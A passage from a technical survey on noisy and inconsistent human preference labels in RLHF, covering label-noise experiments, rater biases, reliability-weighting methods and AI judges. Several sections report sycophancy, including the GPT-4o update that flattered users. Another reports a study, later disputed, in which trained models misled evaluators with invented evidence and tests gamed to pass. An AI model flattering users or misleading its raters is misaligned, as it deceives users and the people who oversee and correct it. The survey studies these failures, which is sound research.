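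When the longer answer is also the better one, it gets 85% of the votes. A reward model that scores answers on just these two features would reproduce both results by rewarding length more than quality, with 0.97 points for being longer and 0.77 for being better.

If 55% of raters prefer a longer, worse answer, the reward model scores it only 0.20 higher than the better one. But after reinforcement learning at $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started with an even split between the two would give the worse answer 88% of the time. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) formally analyze this kind of amplification.

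Checks of rater consistency won't reveal this bias, because people who always pick the longer answer are perfectly consistent.

### Experiments with reversed labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how noisy preference labels affect a trained policy. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences for Reddit post summaries and helpful dialogue. They reversed a chosen share of its labels and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the altered set. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the SFT model it started from.

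The abstract reports that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Xu and colleagues repeat this claim, and *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats it in looser terms. Neither paper mentions that the loss depends on how noisy the labels already are. Below 30% noise, each further 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The losses of 20 to 30 points came only above 40%, where the labels were already close to random. The trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time with 45% of labels reversed, and training did harm only at 50%.

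The formula for random errors helps explain the curve. Raising the noise from zero to 10% removes a fifth of the margin in the labels, which a large dataset can compensate for, but raising it from 40% to 50% removes all the margin that is left.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tested errors other than uniform flips, including errors that were more likely when two answers were close in quality. At the same overall error rate, they all did about the same damage. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help.

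Real datasets are harder to place on this curve. Gao, Alon and Metzler put the usual noise rate at 20% to 40%, which would be mostly on the gentler part. But their figure for human raters, 19% to 37% on MT-Bench, includes every label that differs from the ground truth, which can be, for example, an expert's preference. Some of those differences will be matters of taste, so the rate of plain mistakes is probably lower.

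Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze theoretically when training tolerates noise. They assume that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate on new examples stays near zero until the noise approaches 50%. If they overlap more, accuracy falls at lower noise levels, and the data needed to prevent this grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$ (ignoring logarithmic factors), the same factor as in the simple vote.

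They tested this on Llama 3 models with DPO and two related methods, raising the noise from 0% to 50% in steps of five points. The data came from an Anthropic collection of statements expressing a particular trait or its opposite. Accuracy withstood more noise for a trait whose two clusters were far apart than for one whose clusters were close. An instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model separated the clusters best and tolerated the most noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated the least. However, the statements were short and had a clear right answer, and the test measured whether the model ranked them correctly, not how well it wrote.

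Results from 2026 are mixed for plain DPO and better for variants designed to cope with noise:

- **Safety data.** *CompassDPO* covers flip rates of up to 30% on a public safety dataset. Every method got worse as the noise rose, and *CompassDPO* (2026) describes plain DPO as highly sensitive. Two standard corrections slowed the decline but still lost noticeably at the higher rates.
- **General chat data.** In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on labels with 5% to 30% reversed. The paper's own correction did best at every rate.
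- **Noisy labels against clean ones.** In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with the proposed method on labels with 10%, 20% and 30% reversed beat a model trained with plain DPO on clean labels in 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons.

The small rise from 53.4% to 55.1% in that last result may not be due to the noise. The comparison was between different methods, and the new one may be better than DPO even on clean data. Accuracy on clean preference pairs also fell slightly. The safer reading of these experiments is that random noise of 10% to 30% does moderate harm in most settings and more harm when the two answers are hard to tell apart.

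Another approach is to look for bad labels in an existing dataset. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged their scores. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer the rater had rejected. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater chose "That's a tough one." over a paragraph of sensible study advice.

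The researchers then sorted the pairs by how strongly the ten models supported the label and trained new reward models on each tenth separately. The bottom two tenths produced reward models that did worse than chance, the next two produced models that performed at roughly chance, and the rest produced useful ones. This confirms that many labels in the bottom group contradict the rest of the data. The experiment doesn't show whether those raters made mistakes or had different preferences. Im and Li cite this work for the claim that HH-RLHF contains 25% to 30% noise, but the 25% is the share of labels that disagreed with the reward models' scores, and these labels haven't been confirmed as mistakes.

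Experiments that reverse labels on purpose are also limited because they treat the original labels as correct. If those labels are biased towards long or flattering responses, that bias is in the training data and often in the test data too.

### What raters reward by mistake

Raters' preference for confident answers is one of the better documented biases. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of model answers and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting what the request had said.

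In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. Across all answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score.

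In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters marked answers that belonged to a different prompt as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts without regard to the prompt. Carelessness is not a good explanation, because the raters correctly scored these answers lower over 97% of the time. Their poor overall impression of the answers seems to have affected their judgement of accuracy.

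The correlation of 0.68 doesn't establish which way the influence runs, since good answers may sound more assured. The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models that raters scored equally highly. They call this finding preliminary, and it rests on one model that differs from the others in many ways besides RLHF.

Preferring longer answers is harder to classify as a mistake, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. It is a mistake when raters or the reward model favor length that adds nothing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues with a reward model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The policy trained against that reward model produced long answers of lower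 quality.

Raters also prefer responses that agree with them. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's stated view. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, abandoned correct answers when the user asked "are you sure?", leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated the user's errors.

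Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in Anthropic's preference data. In a minority of cases, human raters and the reward models trained on their choices preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one that didn't. Even a mild preference for agreement, too weak to matter when the better answer wins by a wide margin, can change the result when raters can't easily check the facts, because the other votes are then close to evenly split.

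### Does RLHF teach models to mislead their raters?

If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, a policy could learn to write more of them. Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then PPO, and asked people to judge answers from before and after PPO.

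The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgments by people who evaluated such arguments without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The programming task used no reward model or human labels. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

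The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. Correctness barely changed after PPO, but the evaluators' judgements did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
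| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after PPO and spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO. According to Wen and colleagues, the models' arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible. One argument defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics. The programs had become harder to read, and the faulty ones more often passed the few tests evaluators wrote. Training on actual correctness instead made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

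The table shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code behind these numbers and reported major bugs, which they say made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments remain uncorrected and unconfirmed.

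Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, which they say is clear in theory and has happened in practice. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen, because a policy that learns to sound more certain would both gain approval and hide its errors. But they didn't train a model on their ratings to test this.

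### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days users were posting examples of its extravagant flattery. The model congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication and called an absurd business plan ready for investors. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

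OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in two posts. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May. The company blamed a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It wrote that this signal had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the users' ratings favour the flattering one by 2 points. If the new signal has weight $w$ and the old one $1-w$, the honest answer leads by

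$$(1-w)\times 1 - w\times 2 = 1 - 3w$$

Once the new signal has more than a third of the weight, training favours flattery, although the primary signal still prefers honesty as much as before. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's own mix of signals was surely more complicated.)

OpenAI blamed a signal that came from users rating answers to their own questions, not from paid raters comparing two answers. A user who has just described a plan has a personal stake in hearing that it is good, and a thumbs-up records how the answer felt at that moment. The episode is therefore strong evidence that approval can be a biased reward, but weaker evidence about the comparisons that most reward models learn from. This evidence also depends on OpenAI's own diagnosis of the cause.

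OpenAI also acknowledged that its pre-launch checks did not adequately cover sycophancy, and that it launched the model although some internal testers had said it seemed off. An evaluation based on user approval would not have helped, because it would have had the same bias as the signal that caused the problem.

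## How can inconsistent ratings be corrected or modelled?

A developer who suspects inconsistent ratings can change how raters work, estimate which raters to trust, or train with a loss that allows for wrong labels. These remedies treat disagreement as error. Other methods represent the disagreement in the reward, because raters who disagree may want different things.

### Changing how raters work

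Clearer instructions are the obvious first step. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report with advice on working with expert raters, cites an analysis by Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale, in 77% of the evaluation guidelines they studied from major language-processing venues. That figure doesn't measure how much fixing the flaws improves the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved with clear annotation protocols, but the same data also went through extra verification, so the instructions may explain only part of the improvement.

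*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. People compared short drives in a simple game, where a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. One drive can collect more points while the other reflects better decisions, and reward-learning algorithms differ in which they assume people judge by. Training people to judge by one of these rules brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules and settings. When people had to apply their training in a new domain, their choices stopped following one of the rules, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

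The experiment used sequences of decisions, and the researchers note that the rules mostly coincide for single chat answers. The experiment measured whether people followed a rule, and a developer could teach raters a bad rule just as successfully.

Calibration rounds, in which raters label practice items and get feedback on their differences, raise agreement. For *RoboJudge* (2026), raters of AI-generated robot videos went through four rounds, each with a pool of 100 practice videos. Exact agreement on a five-point scale rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people met once to settle their criteria, and their raw agreement on one question rose from 65% to 74%. Kappa was still only 0.31, partly because both answered yes at least 69% of the time, which makes agreement by chance more likely.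 These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. People who discuss their differences can also converge on a shared mistake, so higher agreement doesn't prove better judgement.

Repeating items can reveal inconsistent ratings but does not correct them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch changes in raters' standards over time. Ghafouri and colleagues, who studied how raters contradict themselves, also proposed repeating a small share of items. Neither source shows that such checks lead to better models.

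### Letting raters say "tie" or "unsure"

A rater who must pick a winner will pick one even when the answers are equally good. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants could accept as many of the three answers as they liked, and they accepted more than one in 225 of 321 judgements. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing raters to choose one answer can itself create the agreement being measured.

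Developers often collect finer judgements and then discard them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3. Its raters marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The developers merged the top two grades and threw away the rest. Liu and colleagues propose turning each grade into a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and training the reward model with

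$$-\,z\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. A plain win has $z=1$ and gives the usual loss. A tie has $z=0.5$ and pulls the two scores together. For "slightly better" they suggest $z=0.75$, with guidelines telling raters that the phrase means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

The method assumes that the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If that share is 80%, better-or-worse labels average 0.8, with a variance of 0.16. Labels with 60% wins and 40% ties have the same average but a variance of 0.06, so a developer needs fewer than half as many labels to estimate the share equally well.

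Liu and colleagues compared four levels of detail in preference labels, from a plain better-or-worse label to the exact population share. Finer labels gave more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Including some ties also helped when the number of pairs was held fixed. No rater can report an exact population share, so the results are better evidence that fine labels are useful than that people can supply them. The suggested guideline also asks raters to predict other people's preferences rather than state their own.

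Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by raters' stated confidence in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They removed the MultiPref judgements that raters had marked "not confident" or "random guess" and trained Llama-3-8B on the rest with DPO. They used two benchmarks on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult requests, but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2, whose 805 requests are more ordinary.

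The filter for low-confidence judgements removed only 1,712 of 41,844. Raters were fairly or absolutely confident in the other 96%, yet two experts judging the same MultiPref pair gave different labels about half the time. Asking raters how confident they are will therefore identify only a small part of the disagreement.

### Estimating which raters to trust

Suppose three people compare answers A and B. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, picks A. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. A majority vote chooses B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, and the raters make their mistakes independently, the chance that A is better is

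$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.144}{0.180}=80\%$$

The numerator is the probability of these votes if A is better, in which case the 90% rater is right and both 60% raters are wrong. The second term in the denominator is the probability of the same votes if B is better. In general, a vote from a rater with accuracy $q$ should be weighted in proportion to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This is 2.20 for the 90% rater and 0.41 for each 60% rater, so one vote from a 90% rater outweighs five from 60% raters.

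Nobody usually knows these accuracies. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate them without an answer key, by alternating between two calculations:

1. Make a first guess at the better answer in each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the current guesses.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is better, as in the example above.
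4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Each round makes the observed labels at least as likely under the model as before, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best. It also needs raters to label some of the same items, because there is no way to check a rater whose items nobody else labelled.

The method assumes that every pair has one better answer and that raters err independently. A shared bias violates the second assumption. If 40% of raters always pick the longer answer, they agree with one another every time and can wrongly receive the highest reliability estimates.

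### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They give each rater a confusion matrix, which lists how often the rater gives each label for each true preference. A cautious rater who overuses ties might have this one (the numbers are invented):

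| True preference | Rater says A | Rater says tie | Rater says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Tie | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 25% | 70% |

The rater's reliability is the average of the diagonal, here 73%. Let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the chance that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true preference is $t$, let $\pi_t$ be the overall share of pairs with true preference $t$, and let $y_{ij}$ be rater $j$'s label on pair $i$. The method alternates between

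$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}}$$

The first formula gives the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that pair $i$ has true preference $t$. The second sets each entry of the matrix to the share of the rater's labels that were $k$, weighting each pair by $\gamma_{it}$. Each share $\pi_t$ is updated to the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all pairs. Once the estimates stop changing, each pair gets its most probable label, and pairs for which that label is a tie are removed from the training set.

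The remaining pairs get a weight that depends on how far the raters agreed. RGPO ignores tie votes at this stage and adds up the reliability of the raters on each side. If a share $P$ of the total stands behind A, then

$$s=1+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \tilde s=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big)$$

The consistency $s$ is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the two sides are tied. The DPO loss for each pair is multiplied by a weight $\tilde s$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The main experiments use $\lambda=1$. With equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 vote has a weight of 0.51, so the contested pair still counts for more than half as much as the unanimous one.

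This weight measures agreement among the raters, not confidence in the label. In the example of the three raters, the estimate favours A with 80% probability, but the weight is only 0.51 because the raters are split. If three raters who are each right 60% of the time had all chosen A, the probability would be slightly lower, at 77%, but the weight would be 0.88.

Huang and colleagues trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and to two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length, while IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard without and with RGPO.

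| Training data | Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 36.9% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref | DPO | 43.7% → 46.6% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 36.1% → 37.6% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 51.9% → 53.1% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 35.0% → 36.7% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 6.1% → 26.1% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 40.0% → 41.8% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

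RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, counting those on AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates with and without a correction for answer length. The four losses were all with Qwen and were small, at 0.4 to 1.1 points. They were the two on Arena-Hard in the table and the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO and IPO on HelpSteer2. Most of the gains were small too. Only 15 were statistically significant, and ten of those were with SimPO. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 26.1%, came where training without RGPO had gone badly wrong, and the result with RGPO was still worse than the untrained model.

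Relabelling seems to matter more than weighting. On MultiPref with Llama and DPO, the estimated labels alone raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 45.4%. Weighting without reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, and using both raised it to 46.6%. When Huang and colleagues used the raw consistency $s$ as the weight, so that evenly split pairs had zero weight, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 result was 35.5%, the same as plain DPO.

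Relabelling also removes a lot of data, because pairs classed as ties are discarded. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO shortened each pass through the MultiPref data by about 19%. The training set had 19% fewer pairs, which is a simpler explanation than the one they give, RGPO's focus on high-quality signals.

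The evidence has other limits. Huang and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, trained only a small set of added weights rather than the full models, and used AI judges for all the scoring. Some MultiPref raters got very low reliability scores because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first rating on every item as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. The estimated reliability of these six artificial raters ranged from 48% to 70%, but the differences may come from the items if some of these raters cover only items that received extra ratings.

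### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to compare. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume instead that every label has the same known chance $e$ of being reversed, and they correct the loss for it. If $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped, the corrected loss is

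$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-e\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the policy implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers the warm answer. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label says warm and 1.31 if it says blunt. With $e=0.25$, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. If warm is the true label, it appears three times in four, and the average corrected loss is $0.75\times(-0.19)+0.25\times1.81=0.31$, which equals the ordinary loss on clean data.

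The correction removes the bias but makes each update more erratic. It adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the size of every update, including updates on reversed labels. At $e=0.4$, it adds 2 to an update whose uncorrected size is between 0 and 1.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO had an average true reward of 0.88, while the corrected version had 0.99, matching DPO trained on clean labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where they assumed a 10% flip rate, the corrected version improved the win rate over the SFT version of Llama 2 7B by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO.

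The correction did less well in experiments by Cao and colleagues on data with no added noise, where it scored below plain DPO on both models they tried (37.3% versus 40.8% on Llama-3-8B). A single flip rate may describe real errors poorly, and a developer has to guess or tune it.

Cao and colleagues' own method, RE-PO, estimates the chance that each label is correct during training. If the current policy implies a probability $p$ that the chosen answer really is better, and the rater is right with probability $\eta$, confidence in the label is

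$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The method then trains towards the label with weight $w$ and towards its reverse with weight $1-w$. It also updates the rater's reliability to a running average of the confidence in their labels. With the DPO loss, the push towards the labelled answer is $w-p$, which is positive whenever the rater is right more than half the time. For a 90% rater and a policy with $p=0.05$, the confidence $w$ is 0.32, so the push is 0.27, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO. Low confidence in this example therefore weakens training towards the label without reversing it, although Cao and colleagues say that low confidence turns training towards the opposite answer.

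When RE-PO used a separate reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 raters, it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The paper's largest gain for DPO, from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral, came from data without rater identities, where the method treated all labels as coming from one person. That gain depends heavily on the initial reliability setting. The win rate was 35.5% with a setting of 0.9, but about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

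RE-PO also uses the policy to assess the labels it is trained on. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair and estimate it from features such as the length of the answers. With 40% of labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B trained with their method beat the SFT model 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for plain DPO. However, they reversed the labels using a fixed rule based on features of the text, which makes the errors unusually easy to learn. With no labels reversed, a smaller model trained on the same dataset won 66.9% of the time with their method and 67.0% with plain DPO.

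### Keeping the disagreement

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this to detect hidden context, since a wide range suggests that something missing from the model's input is affecting the judgements. A developer can train the policy on a low point in the range, which favours answers that few people would strongly dislike.

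Estimating such a range takes many judgements. With ten raters, the estimate of a true 60–40 split has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the votes could easily look like a tie or a clear win. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most datasets have too few ratings per item for reliable estimates. It instead had an AI model label either 5,000 prompts ten times each or 50,000 prompts once each. However, an AI model's repeated answers may not vary in the way that people's do.

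Developers can also train separate reward models for groups of raters or for individuals. The policy can then answer each user according to the matching reward model. This requires enough judgements from each person, and the benefit may be small, as it was for the returning PRISM participants.

If everyone must share one policy, the developer has to combine the groups' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chua and colleagues cite as an example of a group-aware method, protects the group that does worst:

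$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$. In the earlier example of a chatbot that advises college applicants, suppose 80% of users value an answer at 1 if it leaves out the Pell Grant and at 0.8 if it mentions the grant. The other 20%, who need the grant, value the first answer at 0 and the second at 1.

| Answer | Share of votes | Average value | Value to the worst-off group |
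|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Includes the grant | 20% | 0.84 | 0.80 |

A majority vote leaves the grant out, while the average and the max–min rule both include it. But the max–min rule can give most users a worse answer. If one answer is worth 1 to 99% of users and 0.5 to the rest, and another is worth 0.55 to everyone, the rule picks the second.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would fit its comparisons equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. Developers can instead measure each group's gain over the reference model's answers, but the size of that gain still depends on how consistently the group's members choose. Random choices shrink the gaps between scores, so a careless group can have the same small gaps as an indifferent one.

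Chua and colleagues also object that a method can represent many groups and still return a single answer. They want to preserve every answer that is valid from some reasonable point of view. For the question about Malaysia's independence, that would mean keeping both 1957 and 1963. They present this as a goal and do not offer an algorithm.

### Opposite treatments of the same votes

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the warm answer and 40% the blunt one. RGPO would train on "warm" with a low weight, while a method that preserves disagreement would record the 60–40 split. The low weight reduces the pair's influence on training but doesn't change its direction, so a policy that could fit this pair separately from all others would still move towards giving the warm answer every time, only more slowly. Training on the split itself, with $z=0.6$, would instead move that policy towards an implied preference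 of 60% for the warm answer.

Each treatment suits a different explanation of why the raters disagreed:

| Treatment | What it presupposes | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate reliability and relabel | One answer is better, and some raters are better at spotting it | A minority with different values gets low reliability scores |
| Correct the loss for flips | One answer is better, and labels are sometimes reversed at random | Most raters share the same bias |
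| Reduce the weight of contested pairs | A split vote is mostly noise | The split reflects taste or values, which then count for less |
| Train on the split | Each vote is a fair sample of what people want | Raters were guessing, which makes a clear preference look weak |
| Separate rewards for groups or individuals | People differ in stable ways | The "groups" are partly careless raters |
| Protect the worst-off group | People differ in stable ways, and their gains can be compared | A small group's mild dislike overrides a large benefit to others |

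Huang and colleagues say their estimated preference is not meant to force one objectively correct answer. But in their examples, raters agreed on an explanation of the Sierpinski triangle, a geometric figure, so that pair has a high weight. They split on ways to keep food warm and on a story about two warring duchies, so those pairs have low weights and less influence. Such splits may not be errors, and a developer who wants a model with broad appeal might prefer to keep them.

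Applying one treatment to a whole dataset will therefore mishandle some pairs. If raters judged the same pairs again, a developer could give less weight to pairs where people changed their own answers and keep the disagreement between raters where they repeated them. This requires knowing which rater cast each vote, and Huang and colleagues point out that many public datasets do not release rater identities.

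## Can AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks replace human raters?

Instead of repairing inconsistent human labels, a developer can stop collecting them and get the reward from somewhere else. The main replacements are AI judges (language models that compare or score answers), rubrics, and automatic checks such as a test suite for code. All of them take over the work of judging individual answers, but people still decide what a good answer is:

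| Replacement | What produces the reward | What people stop doing | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | A language model applies written principles | Comparing pairs of answers | Write the principles and check the judge against human verdicts |
| Rubric | A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a formula adds up the marks | Weighing up whole answers | Write the criteria, or the reference answers behind them |
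| Automatic check | A program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests | Deciding whether each answer is correct | Choose the problems and write the solutions and tests |

### AI judges

Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on RLHF, describes Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 for its Claude models. People write a constitution, a list of principles such as "Is the answer truthful?", and the models generate the training data:

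1. **Example answers for SFT.** The model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle from the constitution and revises it, several times over. SFT then trains on the final version.
2. **Preference pairs.** A feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled A and B, and picks the one that fits the principles better. A reward model learns from these picks, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

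Early feedback models chose between two responses, labeled "A" and "B", by comparing the probability of each letter as the next word. Newer ones, called generative or reasoning reward models, generate written reasoning before they choose.

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI label less than a cent. At those prices, labeling 100,000 pairs would cost at least $100,000 with human raters and less than $1,000 with AI. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. If so, the low price of AI labels is less of an advantage, because buying more of them does not remove the bias.

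Recent AI judges agree with people fairly often. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested several on questions about images, excluding ties so that guessing would score 50%. On two benchmarks of human votes, Claude 4.6 Opus picked the answer people preferred in 79% and 74% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 in 74% and 70%.

Yu and colleagues found that prompting AI judges to reason before giving a verdict did not reliably improve their accuracy. Across five benchmarks, one open model's average accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.2%, while a slightly larger model's rose from 73.9% to 74.5%. Giving the two models a rubric for each question raised their averages to 74.8% and 75.1%. The study only prompted ordinary models to reason, and a reward model trained to reason might do better.

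AI judges also disagree with one another. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges marking research reports against the same criteria gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). Kappa was 0.65 for reports from the weakest system but 0.40 for those from the strongest, which is a problem because training is supposed to move a policy towards stronger answers. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two judges ranked answers similarly on whether they combined at least two papers, which can be counted (correlation 0.81). They agreed least on the most holistic criterion. That comparison covered only 26 answers.

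The human labels limit what such tests can show. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that on one of its two datasets, AI ratings under holistic rubrics matched the human score significantly more often when all three human raters agreed. The evidence for high agreement is therefore strongest on the easy items. The rubric's complexity and its method of combining scores also affected how often AI and human ratings matched.

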